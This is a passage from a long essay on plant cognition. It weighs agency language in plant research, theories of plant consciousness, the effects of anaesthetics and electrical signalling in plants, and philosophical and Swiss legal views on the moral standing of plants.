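Agency language's contribution to discovery is hard to judge because Levin and Resnik count control theory among the tools for studying goals. By that standard, every study of a root's set point supports them, but the critics don't object to control theory either. John Digby and Richard Firn introduced the term "gravitropic setpoint angle" in 1995, and Trewavas cites Firn as a critic of his own 2003 article on plant intelligence, so a researcher can evidently find set points useful without wanting to call plants intelligent.

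A fairer comparison separates experiments that drew on control theory or plant physiology from those that drew on psychology or animal behaviour.

| Experiment | Likely source of the idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turning slanted roots above and below their usual angle | Control theory | Good evidence of set points in wheat roots and the main roots of rice |
| Rotating curved poplars on a clinostat | An equation for bending | Strong evidence that stems straighten actively |
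| Sealing wounds in root cork | Plant physiology | Clear evidence of a gas signal |
| Growing peas near thick and thin supports | Research on how people grasp objects | Different approaches to each, reported by one group |
| Dividing pea roots between steady and variable pots | Theory of animal foraging | A switch in preference that simpler responses could explain |
| Training peas with a fan and a light | Pavlov's experiments on dogs | Not replicated |

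Ideas about animals clearly led to new plant experiments. A physiologist with no interest in grasping would have had little reason to compare how fast tendrils approach thick and thin poles. But the firmest results in the table came from control theory and physiology. None of the experiments based on animal behaviour has yet produced a result that is both well replicated and hard to explain without psychology.

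A successful experiment does not prove that the idea behind it was true. In 1669, the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while trying to extract gold from urine. Levin and Resnik hold that cognitive terms legitimately apply wherever using them leads to progress and new discoveries. This goes too far, because mistaken ideas can also lead to discoveries.

They give little detail about plants. They cite seven works as examples of fruitful research on plant roots, but one is about shoot movement and another is about seed germination. They do not say what the language of agency contributed to any of the seven. They also allow that simple kinds of goal-directedness, such as keeping an internal state steady, may be best explained without mentioning agency. This seems to include a root that keeps growing at the same angle.

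Levin's approach suggests one plant experiment worth doing, a version of the two-headed flatworm test on a root tip or young leaf. If it worked, thinking in terms of agency would have contributed to the discovery, even if physiologists later explained every step.

### Animal words for plants

The ecologist Ernesto Gianoli is willing to credit plants with remarkable abilities. In 2014, he reported that *Boquila trifoliolata*, a climbing vine from southern South America, imitates the leaves of the plants it grows on. It can match more than 20 species in features such as shape, colour and size, sometimes without touching them. One vine can imitate several hosts along its length.

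Some researchers have concluded that the vine must see its hosts with simple eyes. Gianoli (2025), in *Understanding Plant Abilities without Animal Metaphors*, objects that even real eyes would not explain the mimicry, because most animals that can see cannot copy what they see, and the vine would still need a way to turn an image into a leaf shape. The idea of eyes also distracts from other explanations, such as airborne microbes that carry genetic material between plants.

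One experiment tested for plant vision by growing the vine *Boquila* beside plastic plants, and the results were reported as support for it. But the groups being compared differed in age and light exposure as well as in distance from the plastic leaves. Age and light both affect leaf shape, so the experiment does not show that the vine saw anything.

Gianoli argues that if every response to light counted as vision, a person getting a tan would have "skin vision". He suggests that before using a metaphor, researchers should ask whether they could describe the phenomenon without it, whether it limits the questions they ask, and whether it captures what is essential.

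"Proprioception" passes this test better than "vision". The word comes from the study of animals, and botanists could say "curvature sensing" instead. But it refers to a definite term in an equation, and it led researchers to ask whether a bent tree straightens when it cannot sense gravity. It also captures the essential point that the stem responds to its own shape. An animal word does little harm when researchers define it precisely for plants and then measure what it refers to.

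Another worry is that using the same word for plants and animals suggests they inherited a shared ability from a common ancestor. According to Gianoli, the two lineages separated about 1.6 billion years ago. Trewavas uses this history to argue for plant intelligence. Plants descend from an amoeba-like cell that engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium, and living amoebae behave intelligently by his definition. He argues that critics must therefore suppose plants later lost an ability their ancestor had.

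The argument depends on his broad definition of intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour. If the ancestor was intelligent only in this sense, then so are plants, and the argument does not show that plants think. DiFrisco and Gawne make a related objection to Levin's view that agency developed gradually. They argue that flight in birds also evolved gradually, but it does not help to say that their flightless dinosaur ancestors could fly to a lesser degree.

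Saying that two species share an ability need not imply that they inherited it from a common ancestor. Bats and birds both fly, although their last common ancestor did not. A pea could likewise learn by association without inheriting the ability from an ancestor it shared with dogs. How the pea learned, and whether dogs learn the same way, would be separate questions.

Rosciglione recommends describing what a plant does, finding the mechanism, and only then asking whether a cognitive term is justified. Levin would start with the cognitive term and use it to get ideas about what to look for. Rosciglione's order is safer for reporting results, but Levin's may be better for devising experiments if the researcher is willing to drop the term afterwards.

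### The quarrel over Darwin and other authorities

Trewavas quotes the historian Sharon Kingsland and the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz, who say that advocates of plant intelligence misuse historical sources to suggest that eminent scientists supported their ideas. They describe "a consistent pattern of distortion", including altered and fake quotations. The scientists include Charles Darwin, the botanist Julius von Sachs and the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who wrote of a "thoughtful" cell.

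Trewavas rejects the whole paper. He replies that scientists normally summarise earlier work in their own words, and that the idea matters more than the exact wording. This is a good defence of a paraphrase but not of a quotation, because readers take words in quotation marks to be the original author's.

Darwin wrote that the root tip "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals". Rosciglione slightly misquotes this as "like the brain of a lower animal", which is harmless because the meaning is the same. Leaving out "like" would be much more serious, because Darwin would then seem to be saying that the root has a brain.

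Trewavas also says that he does not depend on historical figures, since the evidence for plant intelligence is in the modern literature. Yet he defends citing them because, he argues, they were usually first in their fields and so understood them more deeply. But the first people in a field can also have less evidence to work with. Darwin compared the root tip to a brain decades before anyone had identified auxin, so even quoting him accurately does not show that he was right.

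## Does pursuing goals make a plant conscious, or give it moral standing?

A root can return to its growth angle whether or not it has conscious experience. Some researchers nevertheless treat goal-directed behaviour as a sign of phenomenal consciousness. Some philosophers think such behaviour can give a plant moral standing even if the plant feels nothing.

### What Levin claims, and when

Levin's statements about consciousness have become bolder over time. When he set out his framework, Levin (2022) focused mainly on what systems do and said that the framework fits several views of consciousness. He doubted that outside observers could establish much about consciousness itself, as opposed to its correlates.

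He did expect consciousness to come in degrees and to exist, in some form, very widely among systems that build and maintain themselves, which would include plants. He tied consciousness to activity that spends energy on goals. Because he saw a trace of such activity even in single particles, he suspected that nothing in the universe entirely lacks consciousness. But he thought a rock is no more conscious than its particles, because they are not organised in a way that would amplify whatever consciousness each one has.

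In a 2023 lecture, *My talk on consciousness at the Science of Consciousness 2023*, Levin offered no new theory of consciousness and did not try to rule out any existing one. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin again made no claim about consciousness, but asked readers to take seriously the possibility that it exists outside brains. They pointed out that most of the body cannot tell us whether it is conscious, and argued that other tissues share most of the mechanisms and kinds of information processing that people cite as grounds for thinking brains are conscious.

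Their argument applies only as far as consciousness depends on those shared features. A calculator and a burglar alarm may contain the same kind of transistor, but only the calculator can add, because of how its parts are arranged. Consciousness might depend on arrangement in the same way.

Levin has since gone further in a blog post that cites papers from 2026, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, where he writes that he thinks consciousness "goes all the way down". He points out that the number e would have the same value if the constants of physics were different, and that mathematicians discover that value instead of choosing it. He concludes that there is a non-physical realm of patterns, which he calls Platonic space. He then supposes that some of these patterns are active, and that they include goals and whole minds. On this view, a body is an interface through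 which a pattern affects the physical world, and consciousness is how the world looks from the pattern's side.

Closer to Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin checked in July 2026, treats this as a separate theory compatible with his framework. The measurable part of his work does not depend on it. A researcher can calculate K for an amoeba or change a flatworm's set point without believing in Platonic space, and Levin concedes in his post that his ideas about consciousness do not yet influence his laboratory's experiments much.

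The laboratory is also looking for abilities in simple systems that current models of evolution, learning and computation do not explain. Finding such abilities would show that those models are incomplete, but it would not show that the missing explanation is non-physical.

### From goals to experience

Suppose a botanist knew the position of every statolith and every PIN protein in a root, and could predict each bend. This would fully explain how the root returns to its angle, but it would not settle whether the root feels anything, and the predictions would be the same either way. In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers called this kind of difficulty the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process should come with experience.

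The hard problem applies to brains too, so it does not show that roots feel nothing. In practice, each person knows that they have experiences and infers that other people do too, because other people have similar brains, behave in similar ways and talk about their experiences. A root shares very little of this. It corrects errors, but so does the liver when it helps to control blood sugar, and people do not feel that happening.

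Levin has a good reply to the example of the liver. People don't feel their livers being conscious, he says, but they don't feel one another being conscious either. A person can report only their own experience, so their reports cannot rule out a separate experience in the liver. But Levin's reply gives no reason to believe the liver has experience, since it would control blood sugar equally well without any.

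Under general anaesthesia, a patient's body continues to regulate its blood sugar while the patient experiences nothing. So in people, regulation alone does not produce experience that they can report. Levin could answer that the organs still have some experience of their own, but he has no way to check.

Levin gives the same argument for degrees of consciousness as for degrees of agency. Bodies change gradually, so anyone who thinks consciousness appears suddenly should say which small bodily change produces it. This is a reasonable request, but gradual causes can have sudden effects. Water cools smoothly and then freezes at a particular temperature, and people knew this long before they could explain it. Levin partly accepts this point. He says his framework is incompatible with views that draw a sharp line where consciousness begins, but that it could accommodate the discovery of a sudden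 jump.

### What theories of consciousness imply for plants

Rouleau and Levin, in *Brains and Where Else?* (2026), apply theories of consciousness to bodies without brains, arguing that many of the brain's mechanisms evolved before brains did. The main theories differ on whether plants are conscious.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Implication for plants |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Its content becomes available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech | Probably not conscious |
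| Integrated information | It belongs to a system whose parts affect one another so strongly that the whole is more than their sum | Possibly conscious, but perhaps only as separate cells |
| Higher-order | The system represents itself as being in that state | Not conscious, on present evidence |
| Life-based | It belongs to a living thing | Conscious, on the boldest versions |

The best candidate for a global workspace in plants is the signal that travels from nitrogen-starved roots to the shoot and changes what other roots do. Like information in a workspace, it reaches distant parts of the system. But in a workspace, many pieces of information compete for attention, and the winner becomes available for many different uses. As far as anyone knows, the nitrogen signal mainly adjusts the plant's nitrogen supply.

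Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, allows for consciousness in a wider range of systems. A system's score, called phi, measures how much its parts, acting together, constrain its past and future states beyond what they would do separately. Even a simple feedback loop can score above zero, though a one-way chain of causes scores zero however complicated it is. But when one system contains another, only the one with the higher score is conscious. If a plant's cells each scored higher than the whole plant, the cells would be conscious and the plant would not. Nobody can check whether they do, because the calculation would take impossibly long for anything nearly as complex as a plant.

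Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states. A poplar stem senses its own curvature, but curvature is a property of its shape, not a mental state.

The boldest life-based account is Arthur Reber's theory that every living cell is conscious. In *Debunking a myth*, Jon Mallatt, Lincoln Taiz and colleagues object that brain injuries can reduce a person's consciousness, whereas losing cells elsewhere in the body does not, which is hard to explain if all cells contribute. Reber suggests that the body's cells transferred some of their consciousness to the nervous system, but admits that this is speculative. Even if every cell in an oak is conscious, the tree as a whole might not be.

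None of these theories makes pursuing a goal sufficient for consciousness. Life-based accounts come closest, because living things have to regulate themselves to survive, but they would still exclude the thermostat.

### Plants under anaesthetic

The most striking evidence offered for plant consciousness is that anaesthetics work on plants. According to the review *Touch, light, wounding*, Charles Darwin found that ether and chloroform affected the movements of sundews and Venus flytraps, which catch insects. The physiologist Claude Bernard used ether to stop mimosa leaves from folding, and the plants could move again within minutes of coming out of the vapour.

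*Anaesthetics and plants: from sensory systems to cognition-based adaptive behaviour* suggests that plants, like people, might lose awareness under anaesthetic. Levin also finds the similarity significant. General anaesthetics block the gap junctions between animal cells, and he notes that a person's cells stay healthy while the larger self disappears. But this mechanism does not carry over directly to plants, because their cells are connected by plasmodesmata, which have a different structure from gap junctions.

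In *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Hřivňacký, Rác and colleagues (2026) kept five-day-old seedlings in air containing 15% ether and shone weak blue light on them from one side. After eight hours, untreated seedlings had bent about 50 degrees toward the light, while those in ether had hardly bent. Forty hours after the researchers removed the ether, the treated seedlings had caught up with the others.

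The ether slowed the seedlings' growth, but the slower growth did not explain the missing bend, because the seedlings that grew least were not consistently the ones that bent least. The main light sensor still showed its normal chemical response to light, but later steps failed. The auxin-carrying protein PIN3 did not shift to its usual position, and auxin did not build up as usual on the shaded side.

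The seedling therefore detected the light but could not turn toward it. We can explain why it stopped bending without supposing that it lost awareness.

*Anesthetics and plants* (Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson, 2020) gives a general reason for caution about inferring consciousness from the effects of anaesthetics on plants. Anaesthetics disturb basic parts of cells in bacteria, plants and animals, including ion channels, which let charged particles through membranes, and the protein skeleton inside cells. These kinds of disturbance stop consciousness in animals with complex brains by disrupting the coordinated activity of neurons, while in plants they stop movement or growth. The paper adds that if antidepressants caused chemical reactions in plants, nobody would conclude that plants suffer from depression.

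The local anaesthetic lidocaine illustrates such side effects. It numbs people by blocking certain sodium channels in nerves. *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* explains that plants lack these channels, yet lidocaine stops mimosa leaves from folding. It must therefore act on something else in the plant. Lidocaine does not affect the Venus flytrap.

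*Anaesthetics and plants: from sensory systems to cognition-based adaptive behaviour* accepts that anaesthetics act on many proteins, but argues that research on how anaesthetics work should still include plants. This is fair, since both plants and animals have electrical signals that anaesthetics can block. But researchers know that anaesthetics remove consciousness in people largely because patients can describe what they remember. When a mimosa stops moving under anaesthetic and later starts again, researchers have no such report, only the change in movement.

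Another suggestion is that injured plants produce their own anaesthetics, such as ethylene, to relieve pain. Draguhn and colleagues reply that plants also make ethylene when they are uninjured, because it is a hormone that regulates growth and ageing. The repair of root cork also fits the suggestion poorly, because ethylene leaks out through the wound, whereas a painkiller should stay in the injured tissue.

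### Electrical signals

Plants also send electrical signals, which some researchers compare to those of nerves. Both plants and animals have action potentials, brief changes in voltage that travel from cell to cell or along a nerve. Mallatt and colleagues give speeds of 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second for plants and 0.5 to 100 for animals. According to *Potassium extrusion by plant cells*, only a few seed plants seem able to transmit action potentials, so most would lack consciousness if it depended on them.

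Wounds and burns set off another kind of electrical signal, which travels at about a millimetre per second. At that speed it would take 100 seconds to travel 10 centimetres, while even slow human pain fibres carry a signal that far in a fifth of a second or less. The plant may then need between ten minutes and several hours before it can send another. Signals this infrequent could carry only a little of the detail that pain fibres send to the brain, although slowness alone does not rule out experience.

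Mallatt and colleagues consider feedback more important. In brains, electrical signals constantly pass back and forth between regions, and many researchers think consciousness depends on this. Nobody has found two-way electrical signalling in plants. Mallatt and colleagues know that chemical signals pass both ways between roots and shoots, but set them aside because they are mostly not electrical. This is too quick, because neither global workspace theory nor integrated information theory requires signals to be electrical. A critic who relies on those theories would need to explain why slow chemical feedback does not count.

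They have a better argument against a brain in the root tip. In maize, new growth pushes all the cells out of the supposed command centre about every 4.7 hours, so stable connections like those in a brain could hardly form there. A pattern can outlast the cells that carry it, and Levin notes that flatworms appear to keep some memories after regrowing their brains. But nobody has shown that root tips preserve memories when their cells are replaced.

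### The dispute over plant consciousness

In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Taiz and colleagues put the likelihood of plant consciousness at "effectively nil". They based this on criteria that Todd Feinberg and Mallatt had developed by comparing animals. *Debunking a myth* restates the criteria and answers 12 claims for plant consciousness.

The criteria assume that an animal has feelings if it can learn completely new whole-body actions to gain rewards or avoid punishments, and that it has conscious images if its nervous system contains detailed maps of its surroundings. Plants meet neither criterion, while vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and spiders, and cephalopods such as octopuses meet both.

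Some simpler kinds of learning do not count as evidence of consciousness. Researchers have cut the spinal cords of rats and trained the part below the cut, which can no longer communicate with the brain. It learned to associate a shock to the leg with one to the tail and, in another experiment, to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks. If a severed spinal cord is not conscious, as most researchers assume, then a successful repeat of the pea experiment would show that peas can learn but not that they feel.

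Mallatt and colleagues also require behaviour that anticipates a goal without following a trail of stimuli to it. In their main example, a hunting spider on top of a cylinder could see prey on one of two perches. To reach it, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and choose between two winding routes. Spiders usually chose the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one. The researchers had sealed the prey in plastic, so the spiders could not follow its scent.

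*Portia* spiders, which belong to the same group, appear to find such routes by following a simple visual rule, so a detour may require neither planning nor conscious experience. Spider detours are therefore a weak basis for deciding what plants would have to do to count as conscious.

In 2020, Trewavas, Paco Calvo and two co-authors replied to Taiz and colleagues, defining consciousness as the capacity to be aware of the environment and to combine sensory information for purposeful behaviour. Mallatt and colleagues accept this wording only if "aware" means having a felt experience and "purposeful" means deliberate. If "aware" just means able to detect things, plants easily meet the definition, but the definition no longer concerns what it is like to be a plant.

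Trewavas and Calvo also argue that plant consciousness need not resemble the animal kind. Criteria taken from animals could indeed miss a very different kind of experience, so "effectively nil" is more confident than the evidence allows. But that possibility is not evidence that plants are conscious.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo made a more modest case in *Plant sentience? Between romanticism and denial* (2023). They argued that people exclude plants partly because they underestimate how flexible plant behaviour is, and asked researchers to investigate plants as rigorously as animals. The request is reasonable, but flexibility is poor evidence of experience, because feedback and interacting signals can produce a great deal of it.

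Not all supporters of plant cognition believe that plants are conscious. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, attributes cognition to all living things but lists plants as having no subjective experience. *Plant emotion revisited* proposes that plants have emotions without being aware of them.

### Does moral standing require feeling?

A being has moral standing if people should take its interests into account for its own sake. Someone who chops down a neighbour's apple tree wrongs the neighbour. The tree has moral standing only if someone could wrong the tree as well.

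Many philosophers think moral standing requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being that cannot suffer or enjoy anything has no interests to consider. On his view, a plant that pursues goals has no moral standing unless it can also feel. This argument depends on "sentience" meaning felt experience. Dodig-Crnkovic uses the word for any response that favours good conditions over bad ones, and by that definition bacteria would have moral standing too.

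Some people may want to be cautious in case plants do feel. That caution would not favour eating meat, because farm animals generally eat far more plants than people would need if they ate plants directly.

Other philosophers think a being has moral standing if it has a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that trees have interests because they need sun and water. He thought sentience evolved because it helps animals meet such needs, so it would be odd if only sentient beings' needs counted. But he distinguished having some claim to consideration from having a strong one, so a person could accept that plants have moral standing and still eat them.

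Paul Taylor connected moral standing to goals more directly. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he described every organism as a "teleological center of life", whose activities tend toward its own survival, growth and reproduction, whether or not it is aware of this. He excluded the machines of his time because their purposes came from the people who made them. For Taylor, then, agency in Levin's sense is not enough for moral standing, since even a thermostat has it. His reasoning is close to the organisational account of agency.

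Taylor recognised that the fact that an organism has a good of its own does not by itself give anyone a duty towards it. Water is good for a thistle, but a gardener may reasonably ask why that gives them a reason to water it. Taylor answered that people who see themselves as one species among many, and not as superior to the others, will come to respect other living things. Someone can accept the biology without accepting this attitude. Taylor also held that all organisms have equal worth, so he needed further principles to explain why people may kill plants for food.

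Plants create another difficulty for his view, because it is not always clear which living thing has the good. Pruning removes growing tips, each with its own direction, but may help the tree. A gardener who roots ten willow twigs turns one plant into eleven. If each has equal worth, the gardener has multiplied the moral worth in the garden.

### The dignity of plants in Switzerland

The Swiss constitution requires lawmakers to take account of the dignity of living beings when they regulate the use of genetic material from animals, plants and other organisms. In 2008, the country's Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology published a report on what this means for plants. Trewavas says the idea of plant intelligence helped shape Swiss law on the dignity of plants, but the constitutional wording dates from 1992, seven years before he began to publish on the subject.

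The committee agreed unanimously that it is wrong to harm plants arbitrarily. Its example was a farmer who mows a meadow to feed his animals, then knocks the heads off wildflowers on the way home for no reason. The committee considered the mowing acceptable but condemned the second act. The farmer does not necessarily wrong the flowers, however, because his behaviour might be bad only for what it reveals about his character.

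Most members did not rule out that plants are sentient, although some saw no good grounds for thinking so. The committee accepted any proportionate use of plants needed for human survival. A majority also saw no conflict between plant dignity and genetic modification as long as plants keep their ability to reproduce and adapt, a condition that applies whether or not plants feel anything.

### Is likeness to a human brain the right test?

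Levin calls similarity to a human brain "too parochial and limiting" as a test of which beings deserve protection. He is thinking mainly of beings that engineers might build from living cells and machines, but his argument applies to plants too. He is right that the test is too narrow. Many researchers now accept that octopuses feel pain, although their brains are very different from human brains.

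Rejecting that test leaves open what should replace it. Levin mentions concern for all sentient beings, as in Buddhism, but also refers to beings with preferences and goals. A plant that pursues goals without feeling anything could meet the second criterion but not the first. His measures of agency don't settle which criterion to use. For example, an amoeba that finds food faster has a higher K, but that doesn't mean it deserves more protection.

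According to Closer to Truth, Levin wants a theory of consciousness that people could use to work out how much compassion they owe a system from a scientific description of it. A good theory might help them determine whether a plant can suffer, but it couldn't establish the moral claim that suffering matters. Taylor's view requires a different moral claim, that a living thing's good matters even if it feels nothing, and no discovery about consciousness could prove or refute that claim.
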